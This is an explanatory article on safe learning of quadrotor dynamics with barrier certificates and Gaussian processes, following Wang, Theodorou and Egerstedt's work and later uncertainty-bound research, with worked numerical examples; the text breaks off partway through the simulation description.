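# Magnus Egerstedt on safe learning of robot dynamics with barrier certificates

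## The problem of learning to fly without crashing

Researchers in safe learning, a field between robotics, control theory and machine learning, look for ways to let a machine improve its model of its own motion from data it collects while running, without entering states in which it would break or hurt someone. Magnus Egerstedt, a Swedish-American control theorist and roboticist, worked on the problem with quadrotors, small helicopters with four propellers. The central paper is *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, in which Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017) combined two existing tools, barrier certificates and Gaussian processes. A barrier certificate is an inequality that proves a robot stays inside a chosen set of states. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts an unknown function and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

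A quadrotor's controller computes its commands from a model of how the vehicle moves, and the model is always somewhat wrong. The usual equations leave out damping, drag and wind, and the vehicle's parameters are hard to measure accurately. Strong feedback can compensate for some of this error, but a better model lets the quadrotor follow its path more closely with gentler corrections. The data for a better model come from flying, and the most useful data come from states the quadrotor has not yet visited, where the controller still has only the inaccurate model. A quadrotor is unstable, so if the controller goes wrong there, the vehicle crashes.

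At the time of the paper, all three authors were at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Li Wang was Egerstedt's doctoral student in electrical and computer engineering, and Evangelos Theodorou worked in aerospace engineering. Egerstedt had joined Georgia Tech in 2001 and is best known for work on teams of robots. He became dean of engineering at the University of California, Irvine, in July 2021, and has been provost of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill since March 2026. Shortly before he became provost, he said in The Well's *Magnus Egerstedt talks about his priorities* that he hoped to continue doing research.

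In a September 2025 interview with the law firm Foley Hoag, *Conversations With The Industry* (2025), Egerstedt said that people are not ready to "bet our lives" on AI systems, and that existing regulation was not designed for robots that act autonomously and learn. When the interviewer asked about cybersecurity, he mentioned his lab's work on systems that learn safely, including from inputs that an adversary has tampered with.

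He also said that nobody had yet deployed an autopilot, or fully autonomous decision-making in critical situations, based solely on AI. But driverless taxis were on the road at the time, and their passengers were trusting their lives to software that had learned to drive. In California alone the taxis carried passengers nearly five million miles a month by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. Waymo, the company behind them, had been giving more than a million fully autonomous rides a month since that spring, according to its *2025 year in review* (2025). Egerstedt's remark is defensible only because he said "solely". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that proposes trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them, although the learned model also supplies some of the signals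 for that verification. The Egerstedt group's quadrotor works similarly, with a safety filter that corrects a proposed command when it would break the certificate.

His worry about regulation has held up better. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

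### The safe set and the barrier certificate

A robot's state, written x, is the list of numbers that describes its situation at one moment. For the quadrotor Wang and colleagues use nine: three for position, three for velocity and three for the angles at which it is tilted and turned. The command u has four numbers, the total thrust and three rates of rotation. The model then has the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

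Here f(x) is the motion that happens without any command, such as falling under gravity, and g(x) translates the command into motion. The function g depends on x because thrust pushes along the quadrotor's own axis, so the same thrust has a different effect when the vehicle is tilted. In such a model, which control theorists call control-affine, doubling the command at any fixed state doubles its contribution to the motion. Both f and g can be arbitrarily nonlinear in x.

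The barrier function h assigns each state x a number that is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative otherwise, so the safe set is the set of all x with h(x) ≥ 0. This set has to be smaller than the set of states in which the robot has not crashed yet. A quadrotor ten centimetres above the floor and dropping at five metres a second has not crashed, but no command can prevent it from crashing. A useful h therefore depends on velocity as well as position. The designer wants the safe set to be forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts inside it never leaves.

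The barrier certificate that secures this is

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

where γ is a positive constant that the designer picks. Suppose a robot runs on a straight track towards a wall, its command is simply its speed, and h is the distance left. As the robot advances, h shrinks at exactly the robot's speed, so the certificate amounts to a speed limit of γh. With γ = 2 per second, the robot may do two metres a second when it is a metre away and ten centimetres a second when it is five centimetres away. It can get as close to the wall as anyone cares to bring it, but the permitted speed runs out exactly where the track does.

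The general argument is the same. If the inequality holds all along a trajectory, then h cannot shrink faster than exponential decay, and

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0)) e^(−γt)

If the right-hand side starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, so neither does h. Wang (2018) proves a more general version the same way in his dissertation, *Multi-Robot Coordination and Safe Learning Using Barrier Certificates*, by comparing h with the solution of a simpler equation. Any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero can replace γh. If a gust throws the robot just outside the set, where h is negative, the same inequality forces h back up towards zero, provided the robot has a command that satisfies it there.

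An older kind of certificate used the stricter condition dh/dt ≥ 0. This also keeps the robot in the safe region, but it is very restrictive because the robot can never move closer to the boundary. Wang computed safe regions for a two-dimensional system under both conditions and got a much larger one with the looser condition.

So far u has not appeared in the certificate. It comes in through the chain rule, which turns the inequality into

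∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + γh(x) ≥ 0

where ∇h is the gradient of h, the direction in which h rises fastest. At a given state everything here except u is a known number, so the certificate is one linear inequality on the command, and a computer can check or enforce it very quickly. This is the practical payoff of the control-affine form. The certificate is only worth something if, at every state in the safe set, at least one command within the motors' limits satisfies the inequality. When that is so, a theorem by Xu, Tabuada, Grizzle and Ames from 2015 gives forward invariance for every controller that keeps to such commands and whose output does not change too abruptly from one state to the next.

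Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) had already flown five palm-sized quadrotors using barrier certificates in *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness*. The certificates kept the quadrotors from colliding while adjusting their planned paths as little as possible. This work assumed a known model of the quadrotor.

### Why a barrier region can be larger than a Lyapunov region

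The standard way to certify a region before barrier certificates was to find a Lyapunov function. This is a function V that is zero at the state where the system comes to rest, positive everywhere else, and falling along every trajectory, much as the energy of a pendulum falls through friction. If V falls everywhere in the region V ≤ 1 except at the rest state, nothing that starts in the region can climb out of it. Wang and colleagues compare the two approaches on a small system with no command at all:

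dx₁/dt = x₂ + 0.8x₂²

dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂ + x₁²x₂

The system comes to rest at the origin. The authors had a computer search for the best region of each kind, allowing only quadratic functions in both cases, and found

V(x) = 1.343x₁² + 0.5155x₁x₂ + 1.152x₂²

h(x) = 1 − 0.4254x₁ − 0.3248x₂ − 0.8616x₁² − 0.2846x₁x₂ − 0.7549x₂²

The regions V ≤ 1 and h ≥ 0 are both ellipses. These coefficients give the Lyapunov ellipse an area of about 2.58 and the barrier ellipse an area of about 4.25, so the barrier region is about 65% larger.

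The coefficients also show where the extra area comes from. Near the point (0.61, 0.54) on the edge of the Lyapunov ellipse, V has almost stopped falling, so the ellipse cannot grow any further there. At the opposite point, (−0.61, −0.54), V is still falling fast, which leaves plenty of room to grow. But a quadratic V with its minimum at the origin has the same value at x and at −x, so its ellipse must be centred on the origin, and a limit on one side applies equally on the other. The barrier function's ellipse does not have to be centred on the origin. Its centre is near (−0.22, −0.17), further from the point where V almost stops falling. Along the diagonal it reaches (−0.95, −0.95), while the Lyapunov ellipse stops at (−0.58, −0.58). In the other direction it reaches (0.55, 0.55), slightly short of the Lyapunov ellipse's (0.58, 0.58), so it does not fully contain the Lyapunov ellipse despite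 being larger.

A second example, in Wang's dissertation, has a control input and three forbidden discs in the plane. The areas calculated from its coefficients are about 21 for the Lyapunov region and 87 for the barrier region. The Lyapunov region stops growing when it touches one disc, whereas the barrier region can shift and stretch until it touches all three. However, Wang picked V by hand and let the computer optimize the shape of h, so part of the gap comes from the set-up. The 65% figure is a fairer comparison, though it comes from one planar system and one family of functions.

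The Lyapunov function certifies a smaller region, but it also shows that the system returns to rest, while the barrier condition on its own shows only that the system stays inside the region. Staying inside is the more useful property for a robot that is learning. The robot can gather data only at states it is allowed to visit, so a larger region gives it more places to measure. A controller that had to make V fall at every moment could only move the robot towards rest, whereas the barrier condition leaves it free to fly outwards, towards the states about which it has the least data.

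### Estimating the part of the motion the model misses

All of this assumes that f and g are right. Wang and colleagues write the true motion as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)

where d(x) stands for the unmodeled dynamics. The certificate now contains an extra term, ∇h(x)·d(x), which nobody knows, and the method has to allow for its worst plausible value. Writing the error as a function of x alone is already a simplification. Wind that varies from place to place fits it well, but if the quadrotor is heavier than its model, the error grows with the thrust and so depends on u too.

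The robot measures d indirectly. It records how its state is changing, and the computer subtracts the model's prediction, which leaves a noisy measurement of d at that state. To infer anything about d at states the robot has not visited, the authors assume that d is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how fast it can change between nearby points. They then fit a separate Gaussian process to each component of d.

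A Gaussian process assigns a normal distribution to the unknown value at every state. Before any data arrive, the mean is zero everywhere. The designer also chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two states are and hence how much a measurement at one should count at the other. After measurements y at a number of states, the mean and variance at any state x are

m(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

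σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ c(x)

The vector c(x) lists the similarity of x to each measured state, the matrix K lists the similarities between the measured states, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is thus a weighted sum of the measurements, and the variance is its initial value minus the reduction due to the data.

Suppose the robot has made a single measurement, d = 0.5, with noise variance 0.01, and the kernel equals 1 for identical states. At the measured state, the prediction is 0.495 and the uncertainty σ is about 0.1. At a state whose similarity to the measured one is 0.6, the prediction is about 0.3 and σ is still 0.8. At a state with no similarity to it, the prediction stays at 0 and σ stays at 1.

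The formula for σ² does not include the measured values y, so with a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends only on where the robot has measured. This helps with planning, because the computer can work out before a flight which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most. It is also a weakness, because even a very surprising measurement shifts the prediction but leaves σ as small as an unsurprising one would. If the designer chooses a kernel that is too smooth for the real wind, σ will be too small, and neither formula will correct it.

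If the kernel and the noise level are right, the true value lies within two σ of the mean with 95.5% probability, and within three σ with 99.7%. These probabilities apply to one component of d at one state, but a certificate for a region has to hold at infinitely many states at once.

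## How a safe region is certified from uncertain data

Certifying infinitely many states raises two difficulties. A computer can check only finitely many of them, and a guarantee that holds with a given probability at each state separately may not hold with that probability at all of them together. Wang and colleagues handle the first difficulty well, but their probability claim has a gap, which later researchers have closed under additional assumptions.

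### The worst-case barrier inequality

If the model predicts an upward acceleration of 1.0 m/s² and the quadrotor accelerates at 0.7, the measured value of that component of d, the unmodeled dynamics, is −0.3. From such measurements the Gaussian process gives a mean m(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for each component, and the authors take the true value to lie in the interval

m(x) − kσ(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ m(x) + kσ(x)

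The designer picks a number k, such as 2 or 3, which is unrelated to the kernel k(x, x′).

The barrier certificate now has to hold for every error in the interval, so the error to worry about is the one that pushes h down fastest. Where h rises with a component of the state, the worst error is at the bottom of that component's interval, and where h falls with it, at the top. Either way the worst error lowers dh/dt by k|∂h/∂x|σ(x) compared with the mean error. The worst-case barrier inequality is therefore

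max over u of {∇h·g(x)u} + ∇h·m(x) − k|∂h/∂x|σ(x) + ∇h·f(x) + γh(x) ≥ 0

The maximum is the most the motors can do, within their limits, to raise h. The term with m(x) is the effect of the error as estimated so far, and it can have either sign. For example, a steady wind blowing away from a wall makes the certificate easier to satisfy. The terms with f(x) and γh(x) are the same as in the certificate for a known model.

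The remaining term, k|∂h/∂x|σ(x), is a penalty for uncertainty about d. It shrinks as the robot collects data, and the inequality then holds at more states. Even a badly wrong model doesn't by itself prevent certification, because an error that the robot has measured well becomes part of m(x), and the motors can counteract it or even make use of it. When d has several components, the penalty is a sum with one term for each. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, use the same inequality and write the absolute value component by component.

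The command u and the error d appear in separate terms only because d does not depend on u. If a quadrotor is heavier than its model, d does depend on u, and this inequality no longer describes the true worst case.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a line with dx/dt = u + d, where |u| ≤ 1, and let h = 1 − x², so that the safe set runs from −1 to 1. Let m = 0 and k = 3. At the edge x = 1, h is zero and its slope is −2, so the motors can contribute at most 2 and the penalty is 3 × 2 × σ. The left-hand side is then 2 − 6σ, which is −1 when σ = 0.5, so the certificate fails, and 0.8 when σ = 0.2, so it passes.

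The threshold is σ = 1/3, where the largest plausible push equals the robot's top speed. If σ is 0.5 everywhere, a smaller safe set does not help, because the same push would carry the robot over any edge. Certification then requires either measurements near the edge or a smaller k. If the kernel equals 1 for identical states and the noise variance is 0.01, a single measurement brings σ at the edge below 1/3 only if the measured state has a similarity of about 0.95 or more to x = 1. With k = 2, σ = 0.5 just passes without new data.

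### Covering a continuum with a finite number of checks

The safe set becomes a certified safe region once the worst-case inequality holds at every state in it. Wang and colleagues established this with finitely many checks by adapting a technique that *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) had used to certify Lyapunov regions. If the inequality holds with some margin at one state, and none of its terms can change abruptly, it also holds at nearby states.

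If dh/dt has Lipschitz constant L′ and h has Lipschitz constant L, then over a distance r, dh/dt can fall by at most L′r and γh by at most γLr. The left-hand side of the inequality can therefore fall by at most (L′ + γL)r.

Lemma 3.1 in the paper applies this to a grid of verification points, spaced so that no state is further than τ/2 from the nearest one. If the left-hand side is at least (L′ + γL)τ at every verification point, the inequality also holds between them. This is twice the necessary margin, because it allows for the change over a distance τ although the nearest point is at most τ/2 away. The error is conservative, but it means that more verification points are required.

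Proposition 3.2 does away with the even grid. It gives each verification point its own radius, within which the inequality is sure to hold:

r = (left-hand side at the point) / (L′ + γL)

For the robot on a line, let γ = 1 and σ = 0.2 everywhere. With the best command and the worst error, dh/dt is 0.8|x|, so L′ is 0.8. The slope of h is at most 2 in magnitude, so L is 2. At x = 1 the left-hand side is 0.8, so the check there covers a radius of 0.8/2.8, or about 0.29. At x = 0 the left-hand side is 1 and the radius is 0.36, and at x = 0.7 they are 1.07 and 0.38. Three checks, at −0.7, 0 and 0.7, cover the whole safe set. An evenly spaced grid that meets the condition in Lemma 3.1 needs six, entirely because of the doubled margin. If σ rises to 0.3, the left-hand side at x = 1 drops to 0.2 and the radius to 0.09.

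In adaptive sampling, the computer places few verification points where the margin is large and many where it is small. The robot does not have to fly to any of them. In the quadrotor simulation, the points are dense near the top and bottom of the permitted height range and sparse in the middle. They are also denser for downward speeds than for upward ones, perhaps because the propellers cannot produce reverse thrust.

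The reduction in points grows quickly with the number of state variables. Doubling the radius halves the number of points on a line, but divides it by about 512 for the quadrotor's nine state variables. For the same reason, the doubled margin in Lemma 3.1 adds far more points for a quadrotor than on a line.

The weakest part of the argument is L′. In the example, it came from the worst-case dh/dt, which depends only on known quantities such as m and σ. Within the resulting radius of a verification point, the inequality holds for any error inside the interval. Showing that the real error stays inside the interval there also requires either an interval that is valid at all states jointly or a limit on how fast d can change.

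Wang and colleagues take the second approach. They assume that d is Lipschitz continuous and cite Berkenkamp and colleagues for the existence of L′, but they report no value for it in the quadrotor simulation. If the designer's value is too low, the radii are too large and the certified region has gaps where safety is not guaranteed. Readings at two nearby states can show that the value is too low if they differ by more than it allows, but measurements can never confirm that it is high enough, because d might change faster between the measured states.

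### Confidence at one state and confidence at all of them

Lemma 3.1 also states that the inequality holds at all states with probability 1 − δ. The values given for 1 − δ, 95.5% and 99.7%, are probabilities for a single state, but the proof applies them to all the verification points at once without adjusting for the number of points. Wang repeats the lemma and its proof unchanged in his dissertation.

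The probability that every error stays within its bound depends on the number of components. The quadrotor model has six Gaussian processes, three for the accelerations and three for the rates at which the angles change. If their errors are independent, the probability that all six errors lie within three σ at a given state is about 98%, compared with about 76% for two σ.

The number of states matters more. If 100 independent checks each have a 99.7% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 74%. For 1,000 checks, it is about 5%.

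This is too pessimistic for a Gaussian process, because its values at neighbouring states are strongly correlated. A hundred verification points in a small area therefore reduce the joint probability little more than one point does. Some errors are also harmless because they increase h. For each component, the probability that the interval holds at all verification points lies between the product for independent checks and the probability for a single state. It depends on the kernel and the size of the region, and Wang and colleagues do not calculate it. Without that calculation, 99.7% is only an upper limit on the joint confidence in the intervals.

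In their theory, Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided this gap by replacing the fixed k with a factor that grows with the number of measurements and is valid for all states at once. Wang and colleagues adopted the verification points but not the factor. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) describe ad hoc constants as common practice in control and include the paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues among their examples. They accept that such constants may work in practice, but point out that using them forfeits every guarantee derived from the rigorous factor.

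### What a joint guarantee costs

The simplest repair is a union bound. The probability that at least one check fails is at most the sum of the probabilities that each one fails, however the checks are correlated. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use this to bound the error at a finite set of states. For N verification points, one component and one round of certification, their argument gives

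k = √(2 log(N/δ))

For an overall confidence of 99.7%, a hundred points require k = 4.6 and a million require k = 6.3. The increase is slow because large deviations are very rare in a normal distribution, but it can change the result. With σ = 0.2, the robot on a line passes at x = 1 by a little under 0.2 when k = 4.6, and fails when k = 6.3. A robot that alternates between measuring and certifying needs a somewhat larger k, since the intervals must hold in every round.

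A union bound over the verification points does not cover the states between them. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, extend the bound to every state in the region. They cover the region with M small balls, replace N with M in the formula, and add a term for how much d, m and σ can change within one ball. M appears only in the formula, so the balls can be tiny without requiring any computation at their centres. Tiny balls make the added term negligible, and k grows only slowly as M increases.

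For a nine-dimensional cube with a thousand steps along each side, M is about 10²⁷ by their estimate, and k is about 11.7. A robot with a top speed of 1 would then have to bring σ at the edge of the safe region below 0.09, instead of 0.33.

The added term contains the Lipschitz constant of d. Lederer and colleagues note that engineers can often get this constant from simple physical models, and they also show how to use the kernel to calculate one that holds with a chosen probability. Both this calculation and the 99.7% figure depend on the assumption that d is a random draw from the Gaussian process the designer has chosen.

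It is odd to assume that a robot's dynamics are drawn from a probability distribution, since a quadrotor flies in one particular wind with one particular set of motors. Fiedler and colleagues argue that robust control needs bounds for a fixed but unknown function, with only the measurement noise treated as random. Such bounds require a limit B on the function's complexity, measured by its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions associated with the kernel. Roughly, the norm is small if a few copies of the kernel with small weights add up to the function, and large if it takes many copies with large weights that partly cancel.

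Srinivas and colleagues point out that a random draw from a Gaussian process with one of the usual kernels almost surely has an infinite norm, so assuming a finite norm is not a weaker version of the random-draw assumption. A designer has to decide which assumption fits the unknown function, and the guarantee depends on that choice.

For functions of limited norm, Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound that holds at all states, with

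k² = 2B² + 300 G log³(t/δ)

where t is the number of measurements and G is the most information that t measurements could give about the function. With 50 measurements and δ = 0.01, k is above 430 even if G is only 1. No quadrotor could certify anything with such a penalty, so it is easy to see why engineers settled for 2 or 3. Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, built this bound into a barrier condition. They obtained a guarantee for all states and all components together, but with the same enormous constant in it.

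Fiedler and colleagues brought the number down by calculating it from the measurement points the robot has actually used, instead of the most informative ones it could have used:

k = B + R √(log det(K + λI) − 2 log δ)

R limits the size of the noise, K is the matrix of similarities between the measured states, and λ is the larger of 1 and the Gaussian process's noise variance. They tested the bound on 50 random functions of one variable, with 10,000 simulated data sets of 50 measurements for each function. With the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, the average k ranged from 4.2 at δ = 0.1 to 4.9 at δ = 0.0001. The true function stayed within the bound every time. So a rigorous k need not be much larger than the customary 3, at least in one dimension and when B is known.

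The bound can also fail if the kernel is wrong. A squared-exponential kernel has a length scale, the distance over which it treats states as similar. Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a length scale of 0.2 and fitted them with a kernel whose length scale was 0.5. For δ = 0.0001, the bound failed more often than it should for 13 of the 50 functions. They prove that using too short a length scale does not harm the bound. A careful designer can therefore choose a short one, but the robot then learns about a smaller neighbourhood from each measurement and has to make more of them. They also derived a bound that tolerates a slightly wrong kernel. It held every time, but its average width was about 95 in a test where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is too wide to be useful.

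Newer bounds are tighter or cover more cases. In *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for functions with several components and illustrate it on an example inspired by learning quadrotor dynamics. The bound involves no probability because they assume a hard limit on the noise.

Gutierrez and Hoagg also assume a hard limit on the noise, ρ, along with a known limit B on the norm of each component. In place of k, they multiply σ by

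√(B² + p − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y)

where p is the number of measurements and y lists the measured values. If the expression under the root turns negative, the data have refuted the designer's assumptions: B or ρ is too small. A positive value proves nothing, because the function may be much rougher at states the robot has not visited.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, call the lack of a known B a severe obstacle. Engineers rarely know B and generally cannot derive it from reasonable prior knowledge, and a finite set of data gives only an underestimate. The paper proposes sampling the function on denser and denser sets of points, calculating the norm of the smoothest function that fits each set, and extrapolating to the value at which these norms level off. This requires noise-free measurements, safe access to the whole region,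 and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel itself demands. The theory also does not cover the squared-exponential kernel. A quadrotor that is still learning has noisy sensors, and it would have to fly to the states whose safety it is trying to establish.

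## How the quadrotor explores and enlarges the safe region

A certified region can only be as large as the data allow, so the quadrotor has to collect more data without leaving the region it already has. Wang and colleagues organise this as a loop, Algorithm 1 in their paper. The designer supplies a small region that is safe even if the model is badly wrong, and the computer then repeats four steps:

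1. Find the verification point inside the region where the uncertainty σ is largest.
2. Fly there, with a safety filter correcting the commands on the way.
3. Measure the unmodeled dynamics at that state and update the Gaussian process.
4. Compute the largest region that the updated model can certify.

The loop ends when a round adds less than a chosen amount to the region's volume.

Ideally, step 4 would search over every possible barrier function h, but no computer can do this in practice. The designer therefore chooses a family of shapes, such as ellipsoids, and the computer adjusts the family's parameter μ.

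The stopping rule can end the loop too early. Suppose the robot on a line must keep its safe set symmetric about zero. If it measures at the right-hand edge and finds no sign of danger, the region still cannot grow, because the left-hand edge is as uncertain as before. The loop stops after this one measurement because the volume has not changed, even though a second measurement on the left would have let the region expand.

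A rule based on the remaining uncertainty avoids this. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) study a robot with known dynamics but an unknown set of safe states. The robot explores until the uncertainty is below a threshold at every state it can safely reach and return from. They prove that this takes a finite number of measurements.

### Flying under the safety filter

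An ordinary controller proposes a command û that steers towards the chosen state. The safety filter then solves

minimise ‖u − û‖² over all commands u within the motors' limits, subject to

∇h·g(x)u + ∇h·m(x) − k|∂h/∂x|σ(x) + ∇h·f(x) + γh(x) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve many times a second. If û already satisfies the inequality, the filter doesn't change it. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest command that does.

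For the robot on a line, with γ = 1, k = 3, m = 0 and σ = 0.2, the filter's condition for positive x becomes

u ≤ (1 − x²)/(2x) − 0.6

At x = 0.5 the robot may move outwards at no more than 0.15, and beyond x = 0.57 the filter forces it back inwards. If the true error is zero, the robot stops at 0.57, even though everything up to 1 is certified. It reaches the edge only if a worst-case push carries it there, but the loop usually selects a point at the edge to measure.

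Wang and colleagues assume that a controller can always drive the robot to the chosen state. In this example the controller could do so on its own, but the filter prevents it. A larger γ helps, and with γ = 10 the robot gets to 0.94. Measurements along the way also help because they reduce σ, which relaxes the filter.

The assumption is more demanding for a quadrotor, whose state includes its velocity and tilt. The chosen state might have the quadrotor level at a height of 80 centimetres and descending at one metre a second. It can only pass through such a state, and it has to arrive at the right speed. A valid certificate ensures that the quadrotor will have a safe command available once it reaches the state, but not that a route there exists. Prajapat and colleagues require their robot to plan a safe path to the measurement point and back to a known safe set before it sets off.

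### Choosing where to measure

Enlarging the region requires predictions just outside it, but all the data come from inside. The kernel lets the model use those data to predict errors at nearby points, and its length scale limits how far away those points can be. Suppose the robot on a line makes a single measurement at the edge and finds no error there. With a squared-exponential kernel and a noise variance of 0.01, σ stays below the critical value of 1/3 up to about a third of a length scale away, so the region can advance by about that much on this side. The robot then has to move into the new strip and measure again.

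The rule of measuring at the most uncertain state comes from Berkenkamp and colleagues. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that most safe exploration methods choose where to measure by uncertainty inside the safe set. The rule often sends the robot to the edge of the set, because the edge is far from earlier measurements. But it does not account for whether the uncertainty there is what keeps the set from growing. Gravity slows a quadrotor climbing towards the top of its region, so some uncertainty there does little harm, but near the bottom the same uncertainty can determine whether the certificate holds.

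Other researchers choose more selectively where to measure. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, consider only "expanders", states where a measurement could enlarge the safe set, and pick the most uncertain of those. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) proposes measuring where the result would reveal most about the safety of points not yet known to be safe. Prajapat and colleagues prove that a robot need not go to the most uncertain state. It can go to any state whose uncertainty is above the threshold, and measurements on the boundary are enough for full exploration.

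These methods learn an unknown safety constraint, whereas the quadrotor learns unknown dynamics, so their guarantees do not directly apply to it. Wang and colleagues could still have used the idea of measuring where the certificate is closest to failing, without changing the rest of their loop.

### When the filter has no solution

The filter has a solution exactly where the worst-case barrier inequality holds, because both depend on whether the best available command meets the same condition. The filter therefore always finds a solution inside a correctly certified region, but it can fail if an error outside the assumed interval pushes the robot out.

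It can also fail after an update. A new measurement reduces σ but also shifts the mean m, and the shift may lower the lower bound on safety more than the reduction raises it. The certified region then shrinks, and the robot may be in the part that is no longer certified. Prajapat and colleagues prevent this in their setting by intersecting each new interval with the previous one, so that the lower bound never falls, but Algorithm 1 has no such step.

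The problem is more serious when the error depends on the command, as it does if the quadrotor is heavier than its model, because the uncertainty then grows with the size of the command. Suppose k = 3 and each unit of thrust raises h at an estimated rate of 1, with an uncertainty of 0.4. Each extra unit adds 1 to the left-hand side of the inequality and subtracts 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so more thrust makes the worst case worse. If the uncertainty is 0.2, each unit subtracts only 0.6, and enough thrust will always satisfy the inequality.

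Castañeda, Choi and colleagues prove the general version in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021). A solution exists if the expected benefit grows faster than the penalty in at least one direction of the command, and a computer can check this by computing a single number before it runs the filter. They also give a necessary and sufficient condition. The analysis puts no limit on the command, so a quadrotor with weak motors can pass the test and still have no safe command.

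They tested their filter on a simulated car that followed a slower car and had twice the mass used in its model. A controller that relied on the model broke the safe-distance rule after about seven seconds. The learned filter kept the distance after seven episodes and 189 measurements, and in the earlier episodes it stopped finding solutions before the car became unsafe. However, the initial data came from a run that broke the rule, so the car did not learn safely from the start.

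In later work, the robot collects the missing data before its uncertainty reaches a critical level. In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a car tests its brakes whenever its uncertainty about braking nears that level, even if the car in front is still far away. *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) also uses uncertainty to trigger measurements, and it accounts for what happens between measurements.

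In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), Capone, Cosner and colleagues have the robot explore when the filter is about to fail. The robot applies the command that would raise h fastest on the most optimistic reading of the data, measures the result, and repeats until the filter has a solution again. They prove that this keeps the robot safe with high probability if it measures fast enough. In 100 simulated runs from different starting states, this method failed less often than random commands did.

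The quadrotor in their example run took measurements every hundred-thousandth of a second. Its thrust limit was 15,000, about 1,500 times gravity if the unit is metres per second squared. A real quadrotor has far less spare thrust, and Wang and colleagues' simulated one has very little.

### Updating the model during flight

Each prediction requires the inverse of the matrix K + s²I, which has one row and one column for every stored measurement. Computing this inverse from scratch takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Wang and colleagues keep 300 measurements and update the previous inverse when they add or delete measurements.

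Let A be the old matrix and L its known inverse. The matrix B holds the similarities between old and new measurements. C holds those among the new ones, with the noise variance added on the diagonal. Inverting the enlarged matrix means solving, for any a and b,

Ap + Bq = a

Bᵀp + Cq = b

The first equation gives p = L(a − Bq). Substituting this into the second gives

q = S⁻¹(b − BᵀLa), where S = C − BᵀLB

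and therefore

p = La − LBS⁻¹(b − BᵀLa)

The coefficients of a and b are the four blocks of the new inverse:

| | Old measurements | New measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old measurements | L + LBS⁻¹BᵀL | −LBS⁻¹ |
| New measurements | −S⁻¹BᵀL | S⁻¹ |

Only S needs to be inverted. With one new measurement, S is a single number, equal to the model's variance at the new state plus the noise variance.

The formula in the paper and in Wang's dissertation omits the minus sign in the top-right block and the inverse in the bottom-right one. With one old and one new measurement, a similarity of 0.6 and a noise variance of 0.01, the bottom-right entry should be 1.53, but the printed formula gives 0.65. The error is probably only in the typesetting, since the simulated controller worked well.

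To delete measurements, the computer moves them to the end and divides the stored inverse into blocks P, Q, Qᵀ and R. The inverse for the remaining measurements is P − QR⁻¹Qᵀ. Because R equals S⁻¹, QR⁻¹Qᵀ is the term that was added to L when the measurements were added, so subtracting it undoes the addition.

For 300 measurements and one change, the computation takes on the order of 90,000 operations instead of 27 million. In the simulation, the Gaussian process took less than 20 milliseconds per step. The controller subtracted the predicted error from its target acceleration, and the quadrotor followed its path much more closely than without the learned model.

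At each step the computer adds the most relevant measurement and discards the one least similar to the current state. This works for path following, which needs good predictions only near the quadrotor's current state, but certification needs good predictions throughout the region. Each deletion raises σ at states the quadrotor has left. To do both, a designer should keep a separate, more widely spread set of measurements for the certificate.

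Wang and colleagues also found that the model generalised much better to new places when they left position out of its inputs. This is expected in a simulation with the same wind everywhere, because a measurement at one place is equally valid at any other. If the wind varied from place to place, as it does near a fan, a model without position as an input would not capture that variation.

### What the simulation achieved

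The simulated quadrotor weighed 1.4 times as much as its model assumed and flew in a constant wind that pushed it with a tenth of the force of gravity. Its thrust could not exceed 1.8 times the assumed weight, so hovering alone took 78% of full power. Wang and colleagues had it fly up and down a vertical path and used the barrier function

h = 1 − (z + 0.8)²/0.36 − μw² − (x₁² + x₂²)/0.16 − (v₁² + v₂²)/0.25

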